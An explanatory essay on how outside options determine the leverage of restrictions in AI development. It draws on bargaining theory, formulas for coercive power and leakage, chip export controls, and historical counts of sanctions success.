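# Outside options and the leverage of unilateral restrictions in AI development

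## What is an outside option, and when does a restriction have leverage?

An outside option is the best result a party can get if it rejects the terms on offer. Economists use the idea to explain how two sides divide the gains from a deal, and it applies wherever one party sets a condition on another's access to something. In AI development, for example, governments license chip exports, cloud companies choose whose programs they will run, and developers decide who may use their models and for what. Whether a condition changes anything depends largely on what the other side can get without agreeing to it.

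Suppose a developer called Alder sells access to a language model, and a translation company called Brook uses it for nearly all its work. Alder tells Brook to stop translating intercepted messages for a surveillance agency or lose access at the end of the month. Brook can comply and give up the $300,000 a year it earns from the surveillance work. It can go without the model and hire human translators again, which would cost $2 million a year. Or it can reroute, which means getting the same good or a substitute through another supplier or path. A rival developer sells a somewhat weaker model with no such condition, and switching to it would cost Brook $400,000 a year in rework and lost customers.

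Alder is the restricting party and Brook is the target. Brook's outside option is the rival's model, because switching to it is the cheapest way to refuse. Alder's leverage is the largest cost Brook will bear to keep its access, which is therefore $400,000 a year. The condition costs Brook less than that, so Brook complies. If the surveillance work had earned $500,000, Brook would have left. If the rival closed down, Alder's leverage would rise to $2 million without any change in Alder's product.

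A rival can exist without improving the target's terms. *Outside Options* (Muthoo, 2009) describes an economist who bargains over pay with one university while holding a fixed offer from another. The first university must pay at least as much as the second, but if the two sides would have settled on a higher wage anyway, the offer does not change the wage. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) derives from a model of strategic bargaining that an outside option affects the deal only if the bargainer would actually go elsewhere, a prediction that performed well in the experiment. Likewise, Brook's rival supplier protects Brook only from conditions that cost it more than $400,000.

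### Power and dependence

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do". Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) make the same point in economic terms in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*. A target takes a costly action only if refusing would leave it worse off. The restricting party can make refusing the worse choice with a threat, which lowers the target's outside option, or with a reward, which raises what the target gets by agreeing. Alder could have got the same result by offering Brook a discount of a little over $300,000. The gap between what a target gets by agreeing and what it gets by refusing limits what anyone can demand of it.

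The economist Albert Hirschman applied this reasoning to whole countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which grew out of Germany's economic pressure on its neighbours before the Second World War. He argued that a country that depends on one partner for much of its trade gives that partner power, because the partner can threaten to interrupt the trade. Ordinary commerce between a large country and a small one can produce this dependence without anyone planning it. Recent data support some of this. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes a working paper in which the economists Yang and Liu test Hirschman's predictions. They find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest.

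Dependence alone may not be enough, however. Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, objected that a stronger party can take its advantage in money, and that it gains political influence only if trading some of that money for a concession leaves both sides better off. Suppose Alder has already raised Brook's price by $400,000, and Brook is now so close to leaving that any further condition would drive it away unless Alder cut the price to compensate. Alder would do that only if it valued an end to the surveillance work at more than the $300,000 it costs Brook, however dependent Brook is. The objection holds for a supplier that charges each customer the most it will pay. But a developer that charges everyone the same list price leaves some customers with a great deal to lose by leaving, and those customers may accept a condition without a price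 cut.

### Coercion, denial and clean hands

Coercion means threatening to cut off a target's access to something in order to change its conduct. During the Suez crisis of 1956, as Clayton and colleagues recount, the United States threatened to withdraw support for Britain's foreign exchange reserves while the pound was under attack, and Britain agreed to pull its troops back from the canal. Denial means withholding a good so that the target has less of it, whether or not its conduct changes. The chip controls that the United States and its allies introduced from 2022 are mainly a form of denial. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, their purpose was to constrain China's development of AI and high-end chips.

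When a restriction is meant to coerce, whether the target gives in depends on its outside option. When the aim is denial, there may be no demand to give in to, and the outside option determines how much the target still has after turning to other sources.

Some restrictions can achieve their purpose even if the target carries on as before. A company may refuse to sell to a weapons maker because it wants no part in the product, knowing that a competitor will take the order next week. It achieves that aim once it stops supplying, whatever the weapons maker does afterwards. A restriction can also be a signal. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, point out that a government makes its condemnation more believable by accepting costs to its own citizens, and that the audience includes other parties tempted to behave as the target did. The signal succeeds if that audience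 takes notice.

Whether a restriction counts as effective can depend on which of these purposes it is judged against. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report research on targeted United Nations sanctions that judged each purpose separately. Sanctions meant to coerce were effective 10% of the time, and those meant to constrain or to signal 27% of the time. One measure can serve several purposes at once. For example, freezing a financier's assets presses that person to stop and also leaves an armed group short of money. A restricting party whose threat has failed can always say later that it only wanted to send a message, so the purpose it declared at the start deserves more weight than the one it declares afterwards.

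### The AI supply chain

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the chain into five layers: computing power, infrastructure (such as data centres and cloud services), data tools, models, and applications. Computing power has its own supply chain, which begins with the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Chip manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, use them to make logic dies, the parts of a chip that calculate.

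A frontier AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, according to *AI chip supply chain constraints* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the logic die and feeds it data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the pieces on a single base. Three companies make the memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI counts them, along with TSMC and ASML, among the main chokepoints, where an input has very few suppliers and no close substitute in the short run. Designers such as Nvidia and Google sell the finished chips or install them in their own data centres. Cloud companies rent out the computing power, developers train and run models on it, and application companies build products on the models.

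| Layer | Who can impose a condition | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | The toolmaker's government; the United States, if the machine uses American technology | Export licence, or refusal of one |
| Memory and packaging | The manufacturers and their governments | Choice of which customers get scarce capacity; export licence |
| AI chips | Governments; chip designers | Licence with performance limits or a payment; choice of customers |
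| Cloud computing | Cloud companies | Contract terms; closure of an account |
| Models | Developers; their governments; the model, through its trained behaviour | Terms of use; bans on classes of customer; withdrawal by order; refusal of a single request |
| Applications | Application companies | Terms of use; suspension of a user |

A company can impose restrictions in one layer and be subject to them in another. OpenAI and Anthropic set conditions for the users of their models, but Frost and colleagues note that both have a limited presence in the chip and cloud markets, where they rely on partners.

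Governments do most of the restricting at the top of the table. The Netherlands has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, though *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report from the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that toolmakers kept supplying large quantities of other highly capable equipment. American rules also apply to foreign companies that use American technology, including ASML, according to a policy brief from the Washington research institute FDD (2026). The threat to withhold these machines gives leverage only while China cannot buy or build close substitutes.

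In January 2026 the United States moved certain chips bound for China from a "presumption of denial" to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must fall below set levels of both processing power and memory bandwidth and already be on sale in the United States, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A month earlier, President Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell its second-best AI chip, the H200, to China in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Nvidia, an American supplier, had to accept that condition.

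According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States enforced export controls on access to a running AI model in 2026, which legal commentators called a first. Earlier controls had covered shipments of chips and transfers of model weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves. Customers who use a model through its developer's servers can lose access overnight.

An open-weight model is different because its developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it without permission. When Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimated how much AI service the world's newest Nvidia chips could deliver, it could assume that they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that was then the most capable open one on Epoch's index. For a customer like Brook, such a model is an outside option that no supplier can withdraw once the customer has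 downloaded it. The customer still needs chips, or a cloud company willing to rent them, so a restriction on chips or cloud services keeps its force. A government can also stop the next release, even if it cannot recall the last one. *Sovereign by necessity?* observes that China could restrict future generations of its firms' models.

The usual unit for comparing supplies of different chips is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*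 put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The H100-equivalent is based on chips' stated specifications, and real performance can fall short of them. It also leaves out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, so two stocks of chips with the same H100-equivalent total can be suited to different uses. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index that adds memory and data-exchange speed, for comparing how well hardware runs finished models.

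### The counterfactual test

Dahl's definition contains the word "otherwise", and judging a restriction is difficult mostly because it requires knowing what the target would otherwise have done. Dahl described a person on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would call this power, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who makes drivers turn at a junction where they would normally go straight does have power. Dahl measures power as the probability that the target acts when the other party applies pressure, minus the probability that it acts without pressure. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99% chance once the professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power over that reading is 0.98. The measure can be negative, as with a son who goes swimming because his father asked him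 to stay home and mow the lawn.

Neither compliance nor evasion is enough to show whether a restriction had an effect. If Brook had already decided to drop the surveillance agency because it paid late, Brook would comply fully with Alder's condition, but the condition would have no effect. Now suppose Brook evades the condition by moving to the rival, but the move takes eight months and the agency has to wait that long for its translations. The restriction failed to coerce Brook, but it denied the agency translations for eight months. Biersteker and van Bergeijk count a sanction as having a result when it forces the target to make costly changes in how it gets its supplies.

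Nobody can observe what would have happened without a restriction, so researchers use a comparison instead. The House committee compared toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies that were already restricted with their sales to companies that were restricted only later. From the difference, the committee concluded that restrictions hinder the named companies when strictly applied. It also found that Chinese companies hid their identities to get around the rules. Because equipment refused to one company may reach another, the comparison is better evidence about individual companies than about China's total supply.

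Timing also makes a restriction's effect hard to measure. CSIS concludes that the chip controls accelerated China's drive for self-reliance in semiconductors, but it also calls that drive long-standing. Only the acceleration is an effect of the controls, and measuring it requires an estimate of how fast China would have moved without them. In Clayton and colleagues' model, producers who expect to be cut off move production home beforehand, so a comparison that starts on the day of the ban misses part of the response.

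A threat that works may never be carried out, which leaves no cut-off to study. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, use language models to look for such cases in analysts' reports and companies' earnings calls. Western firms largely reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China, and Chinese firms responded to the chip controls with more research at home. These are the firms' own accounts, and a company has reasons to tell investors that a government forced it into a decision it might have made anyway.

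## How do alternatives determine the size of the leverage?

Brook complied with Alder's condition because losing access would have cost it more than giving up the surveillance work. Economists write this comparison as a participation constraint, an inequality that must hold for a party to stay in a deal. Let V be what the target earns with full access and no condition attached, C the cost of meeting the condition, and V° what the target earns if it refuses and turns elsewhere. The target complies only if

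V − C ≥ V°

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) build a model around this inequality in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. A powerful country, which they call a hegemon, threatens to cut foreign firms off from inputs it controls. The left side is the firm's inside option, its position if it accepts the demand, and the right side is its outside option. Leverage is the gap V − V°, because the target will refuse any condition that costs more than that. Brook's gap is $400,000 a year, and Alder's condition uses up $300,000 of it. Alder could therefore add a second condition costing Brook up to $100,000 a year without Brook leaving.

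In the simplest case, described by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, a firm that can produce nothing without the hegemon's input earns zero if it refuses to comply, so the hegemon can demand its entire profit. Most targets have some alternative, and the hegemon's leverage over them depends on how much that alternative is worth.

### Widening the gap

A threat widens the gap by lowering V°, and an inducement widens it by raising V. If Alder offers Brook a $50,000 discount for staying, Brook will accept conditions costing up to $450,000. To lower V° further, Alder would have to persuade the rival developer to turn Brook away as well. Allies matter to a sanctioning government for the same reason. The United States alone can threaten to cut a foreign bank off from American banks' services. With its allies, it can also threaten to cut the bank off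 from SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks send each other payment messages. Clayton and colleagues therefore estimate American power separately for the United States alone and for a coalition.

Buyers can make threats too, and these work best when the target has few other customers. Clayton and colleagues argue that sanctions on Russian oil and gas were less effective because China and India remained large buyers. A restricting party can also bundle several relationships, so that a target that refuses one demand loses all of them. China's Belt and Road Initiative combines loans, infrastructure projects and manufactured goods, so a country that defaults on the loans risks losing the rest.

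The restricting party must also decide whom to threaten. To stop sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China, for example, the United States could press ASML directly or press the Dutch government to impose export controls. Clayton and colleagues find an advantage in each. Suppose the United States presses a small country's firms to give up Huawei's network equipment, which becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. Each firm that gives it up makes it slightly less useful to the others, but considers only its own loss. As more firms leave, the remaining firms' outside option gets worse, and the United States can demand more of them.

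Pressing the government works better than pressing firms directly when the firms that depend on the hegemon are not the ones whose behaviour the hegemon wants to change. Suppose one firm would lose $10 million without American inputs but uses no Huawei equipment. Another would lose only $2 million, and replacing its Huawei equipment would cost $5 million. Threatening the second firm alone fails, but threatening to cut off both puts $12 million at stake for the government, which can order the second firm to replace its equipment.

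### Measuring the gap

To compare targets of different sizes, Clayton and colleagues define power as the difference in logarithms, ln V − ln V°. A value of 0.1 means the target would lose about 10% of its profit by refusing, and 0.69 means it would lose half.

The size of the loss depends on ω, the share of the target's outside purchases of an input that the restricting party controls, and on σ, the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity measures how readily buyers swap one supplier's product for another's. A 1% rise in one supplier's price relative to the others' reduces the relative quantity that buyers take from it by about 2% if σ is 2, and by about 5% if σ is 5.

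Consider a firm that uses a single input and buys all of it from outside suppliers. When the restricting party withdraws, the firm moves its spending to the suppliers that remain. Their products are imperfect replacements, so the firm now pays more for the same useful amount of the input. Its cost rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

The firm's loss is proportional to the logarithm of this factor, −ln(1 − ω)/(σ − 1). Clayton and colleagues multiply this logarithm by β/(1 − β), where β measures returns to scale. In their model, this multiplier equals the firm's spending on inputs divided by its profit. They use a β of 0.8, which makes the multiplier 4. The table gives the logarithm and the cost factor for four levels of control.

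| Share controlled (ω) | −ln(1 − ω)/(σ − 1), σ = 2 | Same, σ = 5 | Cost of the input, σ = 2 | Same, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 55% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 85% | 1.90 | 0.47 | 6.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 3.00 | 0.75 | 20 times | 2.1 times |

With σ at 2, raising control from 45% to 55% adds 0.20 to the loss, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds 1.10, because the first step leaves the target with four-fifths of its former alternatives and the second leaves it with a third. Conversely, if a hegemon controls 99% of an input and a rival expands from 1% of the market to 10%, the loss falls from 4.61 to 2.30. Clayton and colleagues conclude that an alternative with a tenth of the market can protect a medium-sized economy from much of the pressure, even though the hegemon still looks dominant.

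Ease of substitution can matter more than market share. A supplier with 55% of a market where σ is 2 can impose a loss of 0.80, slightly more than a supplier with 95% of a market where σ is 5. A company that sells nearly all of some product may have little leverage if its customers can easily use something else. As σ approaches 1, the loss grows without limit, because a firm that loses any one of its suppliers can hardly produce.

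Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 1.78 for financial services and 6 for goods and other services. With these values, and at the same level of control, cutting a target off from finance does more than six times as much damage per dollar it normally spends as cutting it off from goods and other services. The American coalition also controls more than 80%, and sometimes more than 90%, of the financial services that many countries buy abroad. Using 2019 data, they find that finance is an important source of American power, while almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing.

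How much the cut-off matters to the target as a whole also depends on the input's share of the target's spending and on home production. In the simplified formula applied to the data, an input that takes 5% of a firm's spending counts for a twentieth as much as one that takes all of it. If a restricting party controls 95% of that input, refusing would cost the firm about 45% of its profit when σ is 2, and about 14% when σ is 5. With the paper's elasticities for goods, a hegemon that controls 95% of a country's imports of an input can impose a loss of 0.60 if the country imports all it uses. If half the country's spending goes to domestic producers, the loss is 0.21.

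### What the measure leaves out

The formula applies to the medium run, because Clayton and colleagues assume that a target can rearrange all its purchases after a cut-off but cannot build new industries. The damage may be greater in the first weeks, since a company that loses its main model supplier needs time to rewrite and test its software. Over several years, the damage may shrink as the target develops alternatives.

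The formula also assumes that prices stay fixed because the target is too small to affect them. A small firm that loses its cloud provider can probably rent from another at the going rate. A country that loses its main source of AI chips may find that the remaining suppliers have little to spare and charge much more for it. Its loss would then be larger than the formula gives.

The threat must also be believable. In the model, the hegemon loses nothing by cutting off a single firm, because each firm is tiny. But cutting off a large customer costs the supplier revenue, and the customer knows it. A large customer may therefore refuse a condition that a small one would accept, even if both would suffer equally without the product.

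Estimates of the elasticity σ are uncertain, and the authors call it notoriously difficult to measure. They also warn that broad categories can hide narrow dependencies. China's share of all manufactured goods, for example, is a poor measure of its control of rare earths. The estimates are most useful for ranking sectors, but even the ranking changes if the elasticities are wrong.

### How much of the gap the restricting party gets

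The participation constraint sets the most that a restricting party can demand. How much the party gets depends on how the two sides bargain. In Clayton and colleagues' model, the hegemon makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer and demands the most it can, so the target ends up no better off than if it had refused. Many real negotiations involve counter-offers, which can leave the target with more.

The standard model of such negotiations comes from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which shrinks each time one of them refuses. Each proposer offers just enough that the other gains nothing by waiting. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows that if the sum shrinks by 10% a round, the player who goes first gets about 53%. If offers follow one another so quickly that the sum barely shrinks between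 them, the division is close to equal.

Now suppose that one player can refuse an offer and take a fixed payment elsewhere, called an outside option. Economists have used two rules to predict the outcome. Splitting the difference gives the player the value of the outside option plus half of what remains. Under the outside option principle of Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, the option changes the deal only if it is worth more than the player would get by staying. The table shows what a target gets out of 100 under each rule, and under a take-it-or-leave-it offer, when the other side has no outside option.

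| Value of the target's outside option | Take-it-or-leave-it offer | Outside option principle | Splitting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

If a target gets 50 by staying and its alternative is worth 30, it would lose 20 by leaving, so the other side can ignore a threat to leave. If the alternative is worth 60, the target would leave for it, so the other side has to offer 60 but has no reason to offer more.

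Splitting the difference fits situations in which both sides collect a payment if they fail to agree. *Reference points in sequential bargaining* (Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues) gives the example of two people dividing 80, each of whom gets 20 if the talks fail, so they are bargaining over the other 40. With an outside option, by contrast, the player who leaves collects 20, the other gets nothing, and the remaining 60 is lost.

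In 1989, Binmore and colleagues tested the outside option principle against splitting the difference, a rule economists had often applied without asking whether anyone would actually leave the negotiation. The principle performed well. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2015), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, extended both rules to informal agreements that people are tempted to break. In their experiment, a version of the outside option principle that they call "deal-me-out" clearly performed best.

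Brekke and colleagues repeated the 1989 experiment with 136 students in Oslo. Pairs divided 80 units, which shrank by 10% after each refusal. Each player had an outside option of 20 or 60, and could take it only after receiving an offer. Players who received the final offer got 42% to 52% of the money on average if their option was 20, and 70% to 75% if it was 60. The results did not differ significantly between players who had earned their options in a coding task and those who had received them at random.

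The paper presents this as strong support for the outside option principle. It is weaker evidence against splitting the difference, because both players had options and the two rules often predict nearly the same division. When both options are 20, for example, both rules give each player 40. Neither rule fits the result when the proposer's option was 60 and the other player's was 20. Both predict that the other player would get about a quarter of the money, but these players got 42% to 52%, so proposers with a strong alternative did not use it fully. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) similarly found that people responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts, in an experiment that paid players when they failed to agree.

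The students in the Oslo experiment also took their outside options too often. A player did so in 26% of the negotiations when options were random and in 41% when players had earned them, and each time the pair lost money it could have shared. A target may likewise leave when complying would have served it better, so the participation constraint is an imperfect guide to what a particular target will do.

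An outside option may also be another party that bargains. Brook's fallback is a rival developer, which can raise its price once it learns that Brook has quarrelled with Alder. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller with one item and two possible buyers. If the item is worth 100 to the first buyer and 60 to the second, the outside option principle predicts a sale to the first at about 60. The seller hardly ever has to deal with the second buyer to get that price.

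Abreu and Manea show that this prediction holds if the players ignore earlier rounds. Otherwise, any price from 50 to 100 is possible. The price can fall to 50, for instance, if everyone expects the seller to keep returning to whichever buyer has just refused, because the buyers then have little reason to compete. The principle still holds if the model excludes such extreme responses to a failed negotiation and cases in which the seller approaches a buyer hoping to be refused.

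Leverage also depends on when a player can leave. Binmore and colleagues note that the basic model lets a player leave only after hearing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to save the deal. If a player can leave as soon as its own offer is refused, it can present that offer as final. The theory then allows some outcomes in which the other side believes the threat to leave and others in which it doesn't.

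These differences determine how much a weak alternative helps the customer. Standard terms of use are close to a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so even a poor substitute reduces what the developer can demand. In the table, an option worth 30 cuts the developer's largest demand from 100 to 70. When a large customer negotiates its own contract, the bargaining is closer to Rubinstein's model. The same substitute would leave the terms unchanged, because the customer was already getting more than 30.

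### Denial and the leakage rate

Denial requires a different calculation, based on the leakage rate, which is the share of the withdrawn supply that other suppliers replace. Economists have worked this out for supply-side climate policies, which limit the production of fossil fuels. If one country closes an oil field, the price of oil rises and producers elsewhere pump more.

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive the rate from supply and demand. Let |εD| be the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and εS the percentage by which other suppliers raise their output. Suppose a producer withdraws a small part of the market's supply. The price rises until the buyers' cuts and the other suppliers' extra output together equal the amount withdrawn. The two responses share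 the gap in proportion to their elasticities, so total supply falls by

|εD| / (|εD| + εS)

of the amount withdrawn. The leakage rate is the remainder, εS / (|εD| + εS).

Suppose a producer withdraws 1% of the market's supply and |εD| is 0.5. If εS is 2, the price rises by 0.4%, other suppliers add 0.8% and buyers purchase 0.2% less, so total supply falls by only 20% of the amount withdrawn. If εS is 0.1, because the other suppliers are already near full capacity, the price rises by about 1.7% and total supply falls by 83% of the amount withdrawn.

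Leakage can reach 100% only if buyers do not respond to price at all, or if other suppliers can expand without limit at the existing price. Prest and colleagues consider neither condition plausible for oil, although some people have cited 100% leakage as a reason to keep producing it in the United States. The study's central estimates are that withdrawing a barrel of oil prevents 40% to 50% of the emissions it would have caused. Nobody can observe the replacement barrels directly, so these figures rest on estimated elasticities. The direction of the effect is more certain, since emissions fell in nearly 99% of the 1.53 million simulations.

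Two of their warnings apply beyond oil. First, a withdrawal has no effect if the supply would have disappeared anyway, as when an oil field was about to close because it had become unprofitable. Second, the replacement may do more harm than the original. If other suppliers replace 80% of a withdrawn good and each replacement unit does 1.3 times as much harm, total harm rises by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). A developer that cuts off a risky customer could face this problem if the customer moves to a model with weaker safeguards.

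Leakage also tends to grow with time. Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying supply-side climate policies*, studied 84 changes in oil production taxes between 2000 and 2019. Higher taxes had no detectable effect on production from existing conventional fields, but they reduced exploration and the discovery of new oil. The authors used these responses to simulate a new tax on oil production in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the simulation, producers elsewhere would offset 16% to 37% of the resulting cut in OECD production in the first five years, mainly by pumping more unconventional oil such as shale. By the end of the century, after exploring and developing new fields, they would offset 58% to 82%.

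The lower figure in each range assumes that buyers respond more strongly to price. The simulation may overstate leakage late in the century, because it leaves out buyers' growing ability to develop substitutes. Even so, a restriction that denies a great deal in its first years may deny much less later, which matters if the restricting party only needs a delay.

Unlike the closure of an oil field, a ban aimed at one buyer may not reduce world supply at all, because chips that a company is barred from selling in one country can go to customers in another. The formula then has to describe the target's own market, where εS measures how readily other sellers divert goods to the target when it offers a higher price. If the target is a small part of the world market, a slight premium may attract all it needs. Leakage will then be nearly complete unless the other sellers join the ban or lack a comparable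 product.

The two formulas also simplify in opposite ways. In the power formula, other suppliers sell as much as the target wants at existing prices, and the target loses because their products are different. In the leakage formula, all suppliers sell the same product, and the target loses because the price rises. A buyer cut off from the best AI chips may face both problems at once, since the substitutes may be worse and also scarce, and neither formula alone would then give the buyer's full loss.

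### When coercion and denial come apart

The size of a demand affects whether a restriction can coerce its target, but not whether it can deny the target a resource. Suppose a government tells a military laboratory to abandon a weapons programme or lose its supply of AI chips. Losing the chips would cost the laboratory $50 million a year, but it values the programme at $200 million, so it refuses and the government cuts off the supply. Other suppliers have almost no spare capacity, and with the elasticities of 0.5 and 0.1 used above, they replace only 17% of the withheld chips. The threat fails to change the laboratory's conduct, but the cut-off still leaves it with far fewer chips.

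The reverse happens with Alder and Brook. Alder's threat works, but cutting Brook off would fail as denial, because Brook would move to the rival's model and could soon be translating almost as much as before.

A restricting party that could deny a target very little can still coerce it if switching to an alternative is inconvenient and the demand is easy to meet. But a government that controls a true chokepoint may leave a target badly short of a good and still get no concession, if it demands something the target values more than the good.

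## What does the record of economic sanctions show?

Economic sanctions are the best-documented restrictions of this kind. Researchers have catalogued well over a thousand cases in which governments cut, or threatened to cut, economic ties with another country to change its behaviour. Estimates of the success rate range from 4% to about two-thirds, depending mainly on how researchers define success and which cases they count.

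### Counting successes

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. The second edition covered 115 cases from 1914 to 1990, and the third (2007) draws on 174 case studies. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and called a result of 9 or more a success, so a case needed at least a 3 on both scales. In the second edition, 40 of the 115 cases were successes, or about a third.

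Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined those 40 cases and accepted only five as successes, about 4% of the 115. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and had no more credible reason for conceding. In 18 cases he attributed the outcome to force, meaning military defeat, the threat of it, or a foreign-backed coup or assassination. For example, India sanctioned Hyderabad in 1948 but then conquered it with troops in four days. In another eight cases the target made no meaningful concession. Six were trade disputes, and the evidence on the last three was indeterminate.

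Some of these rejections rest on Dahl's test of what the target would otherwise have done. India changed its agricultural policies after the United States pressed it to in 1965, but Pape found that India had already decided to change them. Other rejections are easier to dispute. Clayton and colleagues describe the Suez crisis as American financial coercion of Britain, but Pape attributes Britain's retreat to a Soviet nuclear threat, citing evidence that the prime minister, Anthony Eden, mainly feared a general nuclear war. Pape credits force when a target concedes long after the sanctions but shortly after a military threat. When the economic and military threats come only days apart, he relies on credible statements that the target's leaders made at the time, and he calls the case indeterminate if there are none. He rechecked only the claimed successes, so his recount could lower the success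 rate but not raise it.

The original count is still hard to defend as a measure of what sanctions achieve by themselves. In 21 of the 40 claimed successes, the sanctions cost the target less than 1% of its national income. The highest success rate, 11 out of 21, was for attempts to destabilise a government, but Pape attributes nine of those 11 to force. His figure is the better guide for a government that has no other means of pressure, but it covers only coercion. He excludes embargoes that withhold particular goods to hold back a rival's military, because they make no demand that the target could meet. The chip controls on China resemble those embargoes more than they resemble his 115 cases.

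Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, report results from the Global Sanctions Database, which covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. In 455 of them, the sanctioning side said it was defending human rights. About 40% of these 455 cases ended in total or partial success, 5% in a negotiated settlement and 15% in failure, while the other 40% are still in force. About two-thirds of the human rights cases that have ended were therefore at least partly successful.

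The database takes these outcomes from public documents and the sanctioning governments' announcements. A government that wants to drop a sanction has a reason to announce that it worked. Felbermayr and colleagues also advise caution about declarations made after many years, when a government's aims may have changed. The number of cases does not measure economic weight either. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Global Sanctions Data Base* that each official document or media report can define a case, so a travel ban on a few officials may count as much as an embargo on a whole economy.

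The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset also includes threats that governments never carried out. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) lists 1,412 cases, of which 845 led to sanctions and 567 ended as threats. The outcome is known for 1,024 of them. Almost half the cases are trade disputes, which Pape would exclude.

| Count | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
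|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, second edition | 115 sanctions, 1914–1990 | Score of at least 3 out of 4 for both the result and the sanctions' contribution | About a third |
| Pape | The same 115 | Significant concession with no more credible explanation | 4% |
| Felbermayr and colleagues | 455 human-rights cases, 1950–2023 | Total or partial success, largely by the sanctioning side's account | About 40% of all cases, two-thirds of those that have ended |
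| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412 threats and sanctions, 1945–2005 | Target gives in fully or partly | 27% of all cases, 38% of those with a known outcome |
| Morgan and colleagues | The same 1,412 | Target gives in or negotiates a settlement | 41% of all cases, 56% of those with a known outcome |

### Threats that never become sanctions

A count of imposed sanctions leaves out the targets that gave in to the threat alone. Suppose a government threatens 100 countries, and 30 of them concede at once. It imposes sanctions on the other 70, and five more concede. A researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 7%, although the policy had worked on 35 of the 100 countries. Researchers call this a selection effect, because the targets that face sanctions are mostly those that had already decided to resist.

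Of the 576 TIES cases that ended in a concession or a settlement, 262 did so before the government had imposed any sanctions.

*Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) tracks the outcomes of 625 of the dataset's threats. The target gave in fully or partly to 134 of them (21%). Of the 491 threats that failed, governments carried out 285 and dropped 206. The target then gave in to sanctions in 93 of those 285 cases (33%). Overall, the sanctioning side won a concession in 36% of the 625 cases, either by threatening sanctions or by imposing them.

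Imposed sanctions worked more often than threats, although they should have worked less often if willing targets always conceded early. Part of the reason is that governments never carried out a third of their threats, and the targets that ignored those threats were right to do so. Without these 206 dropped threats, the success rate for threats was 32%, almost the same as for imposed sanctions. Counting only imposed sanctions misses many successes at the threat stage, but even the sanctions that were imposed worked about a third of the time.

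Even TIES misses some of the effect of threats. An American law that imposes sanctions on any country that tests a nuclear weapon is in a sense a threat against every country in the world. Morgan and colleagues count a country only once it comes into conflict with such a law, because most countries would never have broken it anyway. A few might have broken it if not for the threat, and TIES does not record those cases.

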